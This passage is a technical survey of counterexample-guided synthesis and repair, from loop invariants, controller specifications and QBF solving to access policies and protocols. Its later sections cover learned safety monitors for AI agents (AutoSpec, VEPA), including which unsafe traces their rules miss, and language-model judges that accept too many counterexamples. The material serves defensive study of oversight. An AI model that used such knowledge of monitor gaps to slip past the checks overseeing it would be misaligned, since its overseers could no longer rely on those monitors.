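If H fails the start test, the teacher returns a positive example, a state that H must include. If H fails the end test, the teacher returns a negative example, a state that H must exclude. If H fails the step test, the teacher has found a state p that H includes and its successor p′ that H excludes. H should either exclude p or include p′, but the teacher cannot determine which, because a program usually has many valid invariants.

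One of the paper's programs scans an array of 100 numbers, with i as the current position, and sets j to 1 whenever it finds a 1. Position p, which lies between 25 and 74, always holds a 1, so j must be 1 at the end. A valid invariant is "if i > p, then j = 1". A learner given a few examples might instead guess "if i > 50, then j = 1". This guess passes the start and end tests because i is 0 at the start and 100 at the end.

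The guess fails the step test. With p = 25, the state i = 50, j = 0 satisfies it and the next state, i = 51, j = 0, does not. Other wrong guesses fail at other steps, and the right response depends on the step:

| Step, with p = 25 | What a valid invariant does |
|---|---|
| i = 50, j = 0 → i = 51, j = 0 | excludes both states |
| i = 10, j = 0 → i = 11, j = 0 | includes both states |
| i = 10, j = 2 → i = 11, j = 2 | may include or exclude them |

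The loop sets j to 1 at position 25, so no real run has j = 0 at i = 50. A loop started from that state might finish without ever setting j to 1. At i = 10, real runs do have j = 0. No run ever has j = 2, but having j = 2 at i = 10 would do no harm, because the loop would still reach position 25 and set j to 1.

A teacher who always labels the later state positive would rule out every valid invariant at i = 50, and one who always labels the earlier state negative would do the same at i = 10 with j = 0. Garg and colleagues found that earlier tools chose one of these two options, which could keep the learner from ever reaching a valid invariant.

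Their solution is to give the learner the pair itself, as an implication. ICE stands for examples, counterexamples and implications. The learner stores a set E of positive examples, a set C of negative ones and a set I of pairs, and has to find an H such that

E ⊆ H, C ∩ H = ∅, and for every (x, y) in I, if x ∈ H then y ∈ H.

The learner either includes both states or leaves out the earlier one, for instance by choosing the simplest condition that fits. Later examples may leave only one option. For example, if the stored pairs lead step by step from i = 50 to i = 99, always with j = 0, and the state at i = 99 is a negative example, then H has to exclude every state in the chain.

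Implications let the teacher refute any wrong proposal without ruling out a valid invariant, which positive and negative examples alone cannot guarantee. Garg and colleagues built a tool on this principle, with a learner that tries formulas in order of complexity. The tool found "if i > p, then j = 1" for the array program, and they report that it mostly outperformed other techniques. In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues later adapted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, to accept implications as well.

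Rule sets can produce the same kind of counterexample. Suppose a company lets trainees stand in for managers and lets managers approve payments, and a trainee then approves a payment. The case shows that the company should not keep both permissions, but not which one it should withdraw.

### Requirements that no controller can meet

So far, a correct answer has usually existed and the loop had to find it. In reactive synthesis the defender looks for a controller, a program that responds to its surroundings indefinitely, and often there is none. The specification has the form

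φₑ → φₛ

where φₑ states what the controller may assume about the environment and φₛ states what the controller guarantees. The specification is *unrealizable* if every possible controller fails against some behaviour of the environment.

A single bad case cannot prove this. For each controller the environment may need a different behaviour, so the proof has to say how the environment responds to whatever the controller does. Such a plan is a *counterstrategy*. Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011) used counterstrategies to find assumptions that were missing from φₑ. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013), developed the idea further and took over an example from the earlier work. In this example, the environment controls two signals, *request* and *clear*, and the controller controls *grant* and *valid*. The controller has to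 guarantee that:

1. a grant eventually follows every request;
2. *grant* is off in the step after any step with *clear* or *grant* on;
3. *valid* is off whenever *clear* is on;
4. *grant* and *valid* are on together infinitely often.

There are no assumptions at first. The environment wins by keeping *request* and *clear* on all the time, because *valid* then has to stay off and the controller cannot meet the fourth requirement. The algorithm looks for an assumption that this counterstrategy breaks, such as "*request* is off infinitely often", and adds it to φₑ. The environment can still win by keeping *clear* on and varying only *request*. The algorithm analyses the new counterstrategy in turn, and it eventually finds several sets of assumptions that make the specification realizable. Two of them are:

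- *Request* and *clear* are never on together, and *clear* is never on without *request*.
- *Request* is off infinitely often, and whenever it is off, *clear* is off in that step and the next.

The restrictions in the first set together mean that *clear* is never on, though each looks modest. The controller is then correct only because the environment never uses one of its two input signals, and the designer presumably included that signal for a reason. The second set lets the environment use *clear* and still gives the controller regular opportunities to issue a valid grant. Both sets pass the algorithm's checks, and only someone who knows what *clear* is for can choose between them.

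The most extreme assumption of this kind is a contradiction. If no environment can satisfy φₑ, the implication φₑ → φₛ is true whatever the controller does. Alur and colleagues therefore discard every candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions. This check does not rule out "*clear* is never on", because an environment can satisfy it.

The method finds candidates by treating the counterstrategy as a graph and looking for properties that all its runs share. If every run eventually reaches a state with *clear* on and *request* off, for example, the algorithm proposes the assumption that this combination never occurs. For each type of formula and each choice of variables, it keeps the weakest assumptions that exclude the counterstrategy. The user picks the variables, and if they leave out *request* in this example, the algorithm proposes the much stronger assumption that *clear* is never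 on.

Li and colleagues asked the user for templates with blanks for the variables, then tried the possible ways of filling them in. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables in the template, and many candidates do not exclude the counterstrategy.

Alur and colleagues tested their method on two designs. One was a controller for a lift that serves three floors and may move up only if someone has pressed a button. The specification became unrealizable when they required the lift to visit every floor infinitely often, because the environment could prevent this by never pressing a button. The algorithm suggested assuming either that someone presses a button infinitely often or that someone presses one after every step without a request. Alur and colleagues preferred the first as more reasonable. A designer might equally conclude that the new requirement was a mistake,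 since a lift that nobody calls need not move, but a loop that can only add assumptions cannot propose changing the requirement.

The other design was an arbiter that decides which component may use a widely used on-chip bus. Alur and colleagues removed the assumption that the bus becomes ready infinitely often, and the algorithm recovered it from a single counterstrategy with five states. The algorithm also proposed assumptions under which one component never requests the bus after the first step. The test shows that the method can restore a known assumption, but it gives less evidence about how the method performs on designs for which nobody knows the right one.

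Later work restricts the assumptions in other ways. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) give an algorithm for computing minimal sets of assumptions. Minimality removes superfluous assumptions, but a minimal set could still consist of the single assumption "*clear* is never on". In *Pattern-Based Refinement of Assume-Guarantee Specifications in Reactive Synthesis*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu consider systems with several components and refine both what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. One component's assumption can become another's obligation, so it is harder to add assumptions that no component has to meet.

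Even a reasonable assumption can lead to a useless controller. The implication φₑ → φₛ also holds if the environment violates φₑ, so a controller can satisfy it by forcing the environment to violate φₑ. Some synthesis algorithms prevent this by requiring that the controller always leave the environment a way to satisfy its assumptions.

### Games with more than two moves

In the formula ∃r ∀x φ(r, x), the defender chooses r, then the attacker chooses x. If the defender can respond to the attack and the attacker can then strike again, the formula becomes ∃r₁ ∀x₁ ∃r₂ ∀x₂ φ. When all the variables are yes-no choices, this is a quantified Boolean formula, or QBF.

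Writing out every possible move would solve such a formula, but the expanded formula quickly becomes too long. *Abstraction-Based Algorithm for 2QBF* (Janota and Marques-Silva, 2011) used counterexamples to solve formulas with two quantifier levels. *Solving QBF with Counterexample Guided Refinement* (Janota, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach to any number of levels, with an algorithm that writes out only the moves that have already beaten some proposal.

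They illustrate it with a formula in which the defender sets v and w, the attacker sets u, and the defender then sets x and y. In words, the defender has to meet five conditions:

- At least one of v, w and x is on.
- If v is on, y is on.
- If w is on, y is on.
- If x is on, u is on.
- If y is on, u is off.

Suppose the defender opens with v and w both on. The attacker turns u on and wins, because y would then have to be both on and off. The algorithm stores "u on" and looks for an opening that works against it. With u on, y must be off, which requires v and w to be off too. The defender therefore opens with both off, and the attacker replies with u off. Now x must be on because v and w are off, but also off because u is off. After storing "u off" as well, the algorithm needs an opening in which v and w are both off and at least one of them is on. No such opening exists, so the algorithm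 concludes that the attacker wins after trying only two of the four openings.

The defender chooses x and y after seeing the attack u, so they can differ for each attack. The algorithm therefore makes a new copy of x and y for every attack it stores. With only one copy, the defender would need a single response that works against all stored attacks, which is a harder game.

To find the attacker's reply, the algorithm runs the same loop with the roles swapped. Suppose v and w are both on. The attacker might first try u off, and the defender answers with x off and y on, which meets all five conditions. The algorithm stores this answer and looks for a setting of u that defeats it. The only one left is u on. The defender has no answer to that, so the search ends. The algorithm accumulates both players' moves, as the double oracle method from game theory does.

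The stored moves can take up a lot of memory because each one adds a copy of the formula, and deeper loops copy formulas that the outer loops have already enlarged. If the loop runs n₁ times at the first level, n₂ times at the second and so on, the formula can grow by a factor of n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ. Janota and colleagues reduce this growth by keeping the copies as separate games and looking for a single move that wins them all. They report that their solver, RAReQS, outperformed existing solvers on several problem families.

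In some games, a list of individual moves is a poor substitute for a strategy. In an example from slides by Janota and colleagues, the attacker sets two switches and the defender must then set two others to match. The defender wins by copying the attacker, but an algorithm that stores individual answers needs all four, because each answer matches only one attack. With 20 switches on each side, it would need about a million.

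Janota (2017) addresses this problem in *QFUN* by using machine learning to generalize from individual winning moves to a strategy. The solver builds on RAReQS and won one track of a QBF solver competition. The generalization plays the same role as the skeletons in CEGIS(T), where one failure can rule out a whole family of candidates.

The table compares the four loops.

| Loop | What is proposed | What counts as a counterexample | What is revised | What the final answer certifies |
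|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGAR | An abstract model of a fixed system | A path or loop in the abstract model that violates the specification; it may be spurious | The grouping of states, if the counterexample is spurious | The real system meets the specification, or the path or loop returned is a real violation |
| ICE | An invariant for a loop in a program | A state to include, a state to exclude, or a pair of states linked by an implication | The invariant | The program gives the required result whenever the loop ends |
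| Counterstrategy-guided refinement | Assumptions about the environment | A strategy with which the environment defeats every controller | The assumptions | Some controller meets the requirements in every environment that satisfies the assumptions |
| QBF refinement | A move for one player | A reply with which the other player wins | The list of replies that the next move has to beat | Which player wins, and a winning first move if the player who moves first has one |

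## Turning a counterexample into a change of the rules

A counterexample shows that a rule set decides one case wrongly, but not which rule is at fault or how many other cases should change along with it. The synthesis loop of 2006 did not have to find the faulty rule because the solver filled in all the holes afresh in every round. But people who maintain an access policy or a set of safety rules have already reviewed the existing rules, and others rely on them, so they usually look for a patch that changes as little as possible.

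### From a failing case to a patch

The work has five steps:

1. *Find the responsible rule.* If the system wrongly blocks a request, every blocking rule that applied to it is responsible. If it wrongly allows a request, no blocking rule applied, so the defender has to widen a rule that came close or add a new one.
2. *Choose an edit.* The direction follows from the mistake. A rule that blocks too much needs narrowing, and one that blocks too little needs widening.
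3. *Generalize.* The patch should also correct similar cases that nobody has reported yet.
4. *Recheck old cases.* The defender replays the stored cases and looks for regressions.
5. *Check for conflicts.* Two rules conflict if they demand opposite decisions on the same case. That case may not be in the store, so this check has to compare the rules themselves.

The table shows the usual edits, using the guests, staff and data of the earlier access example.

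| Edit | When it helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No rule covers the case | Add "block guests from confidential data" |
| Delete | A rule only causes errors | Remove "block staff at night" |
| Narrow | A rule catches harmless cases | "Block guests" becomes "block guests from confidential data" |
| Widen | A rule misses harmful cases | "Block guests from confidential data by day" loses "by day" |
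| Split | One rule covers cases that need different decisions | "Allow staff all data" becomes "allow staff public data" and "allow staff confidential data by day" |
| Merge | Several rules with the same decision say one thing | A day rule and a night rule become one rule without a time |

A small change to the text can have a large effect. Removing the two words "by day" doubles the number of requests the rule covers. A defender who wants a minimal change therefore has to decide whether to count altered words or altered decisions.

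### Excluding one case or its whole class

Suppose the system wrongly lets a guest read confidential data at night. The defender could block exactly this request, block guests from confidential data at any hour, or block guests altogether. As in the earlier example, eight conjunctions block the failing request. The narrowest still lets guests read the same data by day, and the broadest blocks everyone from everything.

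Old cases rule out some of the eight possible patches. If an old case allows guests to read public data at night, for example, the patch has to mention confidential data, which leaves four. Neither that case nor the failing one gives a reason to prefer any of the four.

One way to choose is to limit the forms a patch can take. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, apply this to policies on Amazon Web Services that permit more than an application needs. Their tool takes a policy and a log of the requests the application has made, and looks for a new policy with three properties:

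- *Readability.* It keeps the structure of the old policy and changes only the values in it, in limited ways.
- *Soundness.* It allows every request in the log and nothing that the old policy refused.
- *Tightness.* It permits the least of all policies that are readable and sound.

In their example, an instructor gives her teaching assistants broad permissions, holds a practice run and then has the tool tighten the policy using ten logged requests.

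| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| List files | Any folder | Folders under "fall" |
| Read files | Every read action, anywhere in the class's storage | Downloading, under "fall" |
| Write files | Every write action, anywhere in the class's storage | Uploading, in the grading folder |
| Use encryption keys | Every operation, any key, any network address | Encrypting and decrypting, one key, one range of addresses |

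In the log, assistants list the folders fall/sub/h1 and fall/grade/t2. Their longest common prefix is fall/, so the new policy allows every folder that starts with it. A policy that listed only the ten logged requests would be stricter, but it would refuse the first student file with a new name. The tool cannot produce such a list because its candidates are limited to readable policies, and this limit forces it to generalize from the log.

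D'Antoni and colleagues also propose the reverse task, which is closer to counterexample-guided repair. Given requests that the policy should have refused, the goal is to find the most permissive readable policy that rejects them all. Tightening a policy to fit a log can block legitimate requests missing from the log, while rejecting only the reported requests can still allow similar ones.

They report that the tool took under five seconds per policy, removed up to 99% of the permitted actions and still allowed all the requests they had held back for testing. A 90-day log may still miss a job that runs once a year. The method also assumes that nobody made malicious requests during the logging period, since it would preserve the permissions for those too. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) also uses a log, and tightens a policy one permit rule at a time.

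A fault can also run through several rule sets at once. ISO/IEC 9798 is an international standard that defines a family of authentication protocols. In *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication*, David Basin, Cas Cremers and Simon Meier found numerous weaknesses in these protocols, some old and some new. They did not stop at a separate fix for each attack, but looked for the common causes and proposed two design principles:

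- Every encrypted or signed part of a message should identify the protocol, the message and the position it comes from, so that nobody can pass it off as a part of another message.
- Every such part should name all the parties in the run and their roles, unless there is a compelling reason to leave them out.

Lowe's 1995 repair added a name to one message to stop a particular attack. Under the second principle, designers include names throughout a protocol, whether or not anyone has found an attack. Basin, Cremers and Meier showed that the two principles are enough to prevent all the weaknesses they had found, and gave machine-checked proofs for the repaired protocols. The committee responsible for the standard then issued a revised version.

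### Moving a threshold

When a rule contains a number, a second case close to the counterexample can show how far to change that number. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to correct rules that predict whether a driving controller will meet a fixed safety requirement. In the paper's example, a rule predicts a pass whenever the car is moving and the vehicle in front is less than 5.0 units away, but the controller fails in a simulated run at speed 8.0 and distance 4.2.

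The method then looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the outcome agree with the rule. At distance 4.0 the run passes, so the boundary lies between 4.0 and 4.2. A language model receives both runs, the rule and a grammar for rules, and lowers the threshold to 4.1. The loop accepts a patch only if

- no pass rule and fail rule apply to the same case;
- every rule that agreed with the recorded outcomes still does;
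- the patched rule disagrees with fewer outcomes than before.

The new threshold fits both runs, but the rule now predicts a pass only when the vehicle in front is very close, which is an odd condition for safe driving. The three checks would not reveal this, because they compare the rule only with recorded outcomes and other rules.

The experiment has a similar weakness, because it tested the repaired rules on the same runs that had guided the repair. Gaaloul and colleagues took a rule that a genetic algorithm had produced and that disagreed with 27 of 198 simulated runs. Each of eight language models reduced the 27 mismatches to zero on those runs, but the models arrived at different rules. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode mostly removed redundant conditions, while Gemini Pro added conditions on a new variable. Some models replaced a lower limit, such as 0 < x, with a range such as 0 < x <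 8. The stated operating conditions may give no reason for the upper limit, even though it looks cautious.

Every model scored perfectly on the runs, so agreement with the runs could not identify the best repair. Experts' ratings of how conservatively each model had edited the rule ranged from 0.9 for GPT-5 Thinking to 0.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gaaloul and colleagues suggest making the size of the change a separate criterion for choosing a patch. They also found that including a grammar in the prompt does not guarantee a well-formed answer. One model wrapped its rule in an extra pair of brackets, and they recommend a parser that rejects such output.

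### Checking a patch against a property

A written specification allows a stronger check than replaying old runs, because a solver can search for new failures of the patched rules. Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, supports this kind of check. In an Alloy description, facts serve as the rule set, and assertions that should follow from them serve as the specification. The Alloy Analyzer uses a SAT solver to look for a counterexample up to a size that the user sets. If it finds none, the assertion holds up to that size, but larger counterexamples may still exist.

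Early tools for repairing Alloy descriptions had complementary weaknesses. ARepair can make complex changes, but it accepts any patch that passes a set of tests, and people who write Alloy rarely write tests. BeAFix checks patches against the assertions and tries every combination of small edits up to a limit. If it finds no repair, none exists within that limit, but the number of combinations grows exponentially.

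*ICEBAR* (Gutiérrez Brida, Regis and colleagues, 2022) describes a faulty definition of a sorted list that neither ARepair, using automatically generated tests, nor BeAFix could repair. ARepair found a patch that passed the tests but left the fault in place. It found a correct patch only after its developers had written more tests by hand. BeAFix could in principle have built the right expression, but doing so required too many edits.

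ICEBAR puts ARepair inside a counterexample loop. The Analyzer finds a counterexample to an assertion, and ICEBAR turns it into a test. ARepair then proposes a patch that passes the tests, and the Analyzer checks the patch against the assertions. If the patch fails, ICEBAR discards it, turns the new counterexamples into further tests and starts again. The loop leaves ARepair unchanged and only supplies the tests that ARepair's users would otherwise have to think of.

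Some failures don't produce trustworthy tests. For example, the facts may rule out a situation that should be possible, such as a non-empty list. The Analyzer then returns no example, because none satisfies the facts. ICEBAR relaxes the facts or the property until examples appear, but it cannot determine whether a correct description would allow them. It therefore treats tests built from these examples as unreliable and handles them separately.

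On two benchmarks, ICEBAR repaired 5.7 and 2.3 times as many descriptions as ARepair alone. One benchmark, Alloy4Fun, contains 1,936 specifications derived from six models, according to the project's page, *ICEBAR evaluation*. *An Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) continues this line of work, using one language model to repair the description and a second to write prompts for the next attempt.

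A patch can satisfy every assertion and still differ from what the author wanted. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) gives an example about keys to a secure laboratory, in which several repairs satisfy the same assertion. A tool computes a smallest set of situations that distinguishes the candidate repairs, and the user marks each situation as acceptable or not. Two situations were enough to single out one repair, which allows employees to have no key but ensures that no employee's key opens the laboratory. This method resembles the distinguishing-input query of Jha and Seshia, with the user as the oracle.

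### AutoSpec: finding the conditions that matter

Often there is no assertion to check, only people's judgments of individual cases. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises safety rules for agents, which here are language models that run code or control robots. Experts write the first rules, then users and reviewers label recorded sessions, called traces, as safe or unsafe. A counterexample is a trace that the rules misclassify, either a *false positive* (a safe trace they flag) or a *false negative* (an unsafe trace they miss).

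Each rule is a conjunction of yes–no conditions on a single event, such as "deletes files" or "the file is temporary". The rules flag a trace if any rule applies to any event in it. Since a rule can only flag, two rules can never contradict each other. AutoSpec has four edits:

| Edit | Effect on a rule or rule set | Mistake it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a conjunct | φ becomes φ ∧ p | False positives |
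| Add an exception | φ becomes φ ∧ ¬p | False positives |
| Relax | φ ∧ p becomes φ | False negatives |
| Add a disjunct | A new rule ψ joins the rule set | False negatives |

With 16 to 24 conditions in each domain, there are too many possible edit sequences to search. AutoSpec narrows the search with *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that looks for a logical formula that fits given examples. The false negatives are the positive examples, and the false positives are the negative ones. A solver called ILASP looks for the formula with the fewest conditions that holds for every positive example and no negative example.

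Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts, all of which run a package manager, a program that installs software. AutoSpec adds the exception "unless a package manager makes the call". The rules still miss one unsafe script, which, unlike the false alarms, reads credentials and contacts an external host. AutoSpec adds a second rule with these two conditions.

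The logic solver only nominates conditions. AutoSpec ranks its suggestions by how many false negatives they catch, minus how many false positives they add, and builds candidate patches from the best ones. Some patches combine an edit that removes false alarms with others that catch missed cases, since correcting one kind of mistake can cause the other. AutoSpec then tests every candidate on all the labelled traces and compares their F1 scores:

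F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag. Ties go to the candidate with higher precision, then to the one with fewer unresolved counterexamples, then to the one with fewer rules. The loop stops when F1 reaches a target, when no candidate improves the score, or after a fixed number of rounds.

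Ma and colleagues call AutoSpec's loop CEGIS, but it guarantees less than the 2006 loop, in which a candidate had to fit every stored case. AutoSpec accepts any patch that raises the score, so a patch may break one old case if it corrects two others. It also checks patches only against the labelled traces, and no solver searches for failures outside them. When the loop stops, the rules may still misjudge some of the traces, and another sequence of edits might have done better.

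The tests used 191 traces of agents running Python code and 100 of simulated household robots. The table gives F1 scores from the main comparison, except in the last row. That row comes from a separate test in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was tested on the other 30%.

| Method | Code | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules, unchanged | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Random edits | 0.692 | 0.493 |
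| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0.480 | 0.667 |
| Language model as classifier | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0.933 |
| AutoSpec, 70/30 test | 0.957 | 0.842 |

The experts' rules for code caught nearly all the unsafe traces but raised many false alarms. Their rules for robots raised no false alarms but missed two thirds of the unsafe traces. AutoSpec improved on both sets of rules.

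The last row is probably the better guide to new cases. AutoSpec's two scores in the main comparison are identical to its final scores on the traces that guided the edits, although Ma and colleagues describe that comparison as a test on held-out traces. The robot error counts also add up to 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe trace in that dataset. For code, the error counts imply 48 unsafe traces for AutoSpec and 38 for the other methods. AutoSpec's 0.842 on unseen robot tasks is below the classifier's 0.881, but the two figures come from different sets of traces.

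The claim that logic programming raises F1 by a factor of up to 4.8 is based on the code results, where F1 was 0.980 with it and 0.203 without it. Both versions started from a rule that flagged nothing, and both were scored on the traces used for refinement. The version without logic programming ranks conditions by how many cases they cover, and it stopped after two rounds. On robots, the scores were 0.933 and 0.758, a factor of 1.2.

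AutoSpec took four rounds and 20 seconds on code. On robots it took five rounds and 12 seconds, and it was still improving when it reached the round limit. When Ma and colleagues allowed only one edit at a time instead of combining edits, F1 on code fell to 0.72 and the loop took ten rounds. This suggests that a defender who insists on the smallest possible patch can get stuck, because some faults need two changes at once.

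AutoSpec's main advantage over the classifier may be that people can edit its rules. Ten practitioners rated how easily they could modify each method to improve it, and gave AutoSpec's rules 4.83 out of 5 and the classifier 2.73. With the rules, they could point to the condition that caused a decision and propose an exact change, but they doubted that changing the classifier's prompt would affect only the case in question.

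### VEPA: conflicts, regressions and evidence

AutoSpec's rules can only flag. If a rule set also contains rules that allow things, a patch can make rules contradict each other. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agent policies that checks for contradictions before accepting a patch. A language model turns each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the actor, the type of data, the recipient and the authorization. Each rule pairs a condition on these fields with a decision, "allow" or "refuse". If no rule applies, the policy abstains.

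Nguyen and colleagues define the two ways in which a patch can do harm:

- Rules r and r′ *conflict* if they have opposite decisions and there is at least one possible event to which both apply.
- A new policy *regresses* on an event if the old policy decided it correctly and the new one does not. Abstaining counts as a failure here, so deleting a rule can cause a regression too.

Suppose one rule forbids sending confidential data to external recipients, and a patch adds a rule that allows managers to send anything. The rules conflict because both apply to a manager who sends confidential data outside. The verifier can find this conflict without a recorded example because every field has a finite list of values and every condition names a set of them. Two rules overlap exactly when, for each field, some value satisfies both. The patch could restrict the new rule to internal recipients or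 exempt managers from the old one. The verifier would accept either change, since it checks for contradictions and not whether the policy is good.

The language model can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. Its instructions tell it to find the responsible rule or the gap in coverage, check which correct decisions depend on that rule, and propose the smallest suitable edit. After each round of feedback, VEPA tries up to 30 patches and evaluates them in this order:

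1. A deterministic check rejects any policy that uses an undeclared field or value, or that contains a conflict. The conflicting pair goes into the next prompt.
2. VEPA scores the remaining policies on the failures of the old policy and on the cases that it decided correctly.
3. It keeps every policy that no other policy beats, meaning that no other is at least as good on both scores and better on one.
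4. It picks one of these as the starting point for the next patch, favouring policies whose decisions differ most from the others'.

At the end, VEPA selects the policy whose lower score is highest. For example, a policy that scores 0.9 on repairs and 0.6 on old cases loses to one that scores 0.75 and 0.85, because 0.75 is higher than 0.6. VEPA forbids conflicts but only penalizes regressions, so the selected policy may still have some regressions.

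A policy without conflicts can still contain a rule that rests on two or three cases. VEPA therefore keeps new rules inactive until enough labelled events support them. It first assumes that all error rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then updates this assumption with each event the rule covers. With s supporting events and no contradicting ones, the probability that the error rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^(s+1). The rule takes effect once this probability falls to 50%, which requires 13 supporting events. One contradicting event raises the requirement to about 32, and two raise it to about 51. Later contradictions can deactivate an active rule.

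This threshold is fairly lenient. Under this model, a rule that has just become active has an almost even chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would require 58 supporting events by the same formula. Nguyen and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that the policy could grow from sparse feedback. They also acknowledge that the count may include the events that prompted the rule, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

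VEPA was tested on three benchmarks with about 3,300 events in total. It classified each batch of events without labels, then received labels for half of the batch and revised its policy. By the last round, active rules covered 80% to 89% of new events, depending on the benchmark. On the events they covered, the final F1, averaged over "allow" and "refuse", was 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, ahead of the best competitor by 0.02 and 0.09.

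The next table shows the results when Nguyen and colleagues mixed the three benchmarks. AGrail and LiSA store their guidance in ordinary language, which a language model has to interpret for each event. RIPPER and the Hoeffding tree are older methods for learning rules from labelled data.

| Method | Final F1 | Correct decisions that later became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
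| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

The F1 scores cover only events to which one of VEPA's active rules applied, so they leave out events where VEPA had too little evidence to decide. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a version that passes these events to a language model, and report that it did best on the full stream as well. With 10% of labels deliberately flipped, VEPA's F1 on covered events was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA.

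In a further test on the full stream, they removed parts of the system one at a time and counted every abstention as an error. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier, by 0.04 when the search kept only the latest candidate, and by 0.03 when every verified rule took effect at once. At least on these benchmarks, the verifier's checks on form and conflict thus contributed more than requiring evidence before a rule took effect.

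Editing the rules cannot fix every failure. If two events have the same entry in every field but need opposite decisions, no VEPA rule can separate them, and the language model is instructed to report this along with its best patch. The repair then has to extend the vocabulary, which VEPA keeps fixed. Ma and colleagues similarly use the counterexamples that remain at the end of a run to identify where AutoSpec needs a new condition. A missing entry can also make a rule apply unintentionally. For example, a rule that allows sending to any recipient "not in {external}" also applies when the recipient is unknown, unless the rule explicitly excludes "unknown".

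## Repairing rules written in ordinary language

VEPA's conditions use values from fixed lists, but most rules are ordinary sentences, which leave more room for interpretation. For example, a chatbot might have the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Suppose a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot gives the usual dose and adds that it would probably try melatonin. No solver can determine whether this breaks the rule, so a person or a language model has to judge.

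The loop then loses the guarantees that a solver gave it. A counterexample may be invalid, in which case patching the rules in response changes a rule that was working. If the attacker finds no counterexample, that doesn't prove the rules are correct, because nobody can search all possible conversations and the judge may overlook violations in the ones that are tried. The stored cases also become less reliable, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same case at different times. A defender whose rules fit every stored verdict has therefore also fitted them to the judge's mistakes.

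### Cases that a program can check

Finding a counterexample and judging one are separate skills. Competitive programming can test the first alone, because a program can do the judging. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 wrong programs from the competition site Codeforces and asked for an input on which each program fails. A script checked that the input was legal, and a correct program supplied the right output.

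The best model Sinha and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, found failing inputs for fewer than 9% of the programs, although judging by its competition rating it could solve about 48.7% of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers favoured submissions that had passed all the official tests before a human found a failing input, and dropped 58 that failed on random inputs. The scores are also for models from early 2025, so they don't show what current models can find.

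*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for the same kind of attack. The agent can run the target program on small inputs, calculate worst-case running times and write code that generates very large inputs. It supplies only the input, and a trusted solution supplies the expected output, so the agent cannot invent a false answer. Expert programmers inspected 600 of its cases and found them all valid. This result measures how trustworthy the agent's counterexamples are, not how often it finds one, so it cannot be compared with the 9%.

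Before the agent tries to break anyone's program, it tries to break the validator and output checker that will do the judging. It sends the validator illegal inputs, which it should reject, and odd but legal ones, which it should accept. It then tests the output checker with wrong and right answers. When either tool makes a mistake, the agent fixes that tool. In under 5% of cases, the check was such a hard problem that people had to write it.

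In mathematics, a counterexample can be checked by proving that it works. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses one model to propose a counterexample to a statement and another to prove that it works in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. The first model can guess freely, since a bad guess will not lead to a valid proof.

Even an unproven counterexample can help if something else checks the repair. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) gave other models the faulty program and error message from each of 118 failed repair attempts, varying only the source of the counterexample. With counterexamples from a specially trained generator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% of the programs instead of 31.4%, a difference of nine programs. A misleading counterexample does little harm there, because the verifier can reject the bad repair that follows. With rules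 in ordinary language, the same fallible judge may have to assess both the counterexample and the repair.

### A judge that accepts too much

Philosophers test definitions much as the loop tests rules. One person proposes a definition, and another looks for a case it gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this for 20 concepts, including "friend", "game" and "to lie". One instance of a model wrote a scenario meant as a counterexample to the definition, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

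One definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The counterexample was a stressed professional poker player, who is playing a game without enjoying it. Five human raters and the model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, accepted the counterexample. The judge considered children's make-believe with no fixed rules a game, but four of the five raters did not.

Of 60 counterexamples from early rounds, the human raters accepted 32% on average and the judge accepted 60%. The counts imply that the raters rejected 53% of the cases that the judge accepted. The raters, who were the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, also disagreed with one another. Pairs of raters scored between 0.10 and 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.42 against the majority of the raters. It seems to have been about as good as a person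 at telling better counterexamples from worse ones, but it had a lower threshold for accepting them.

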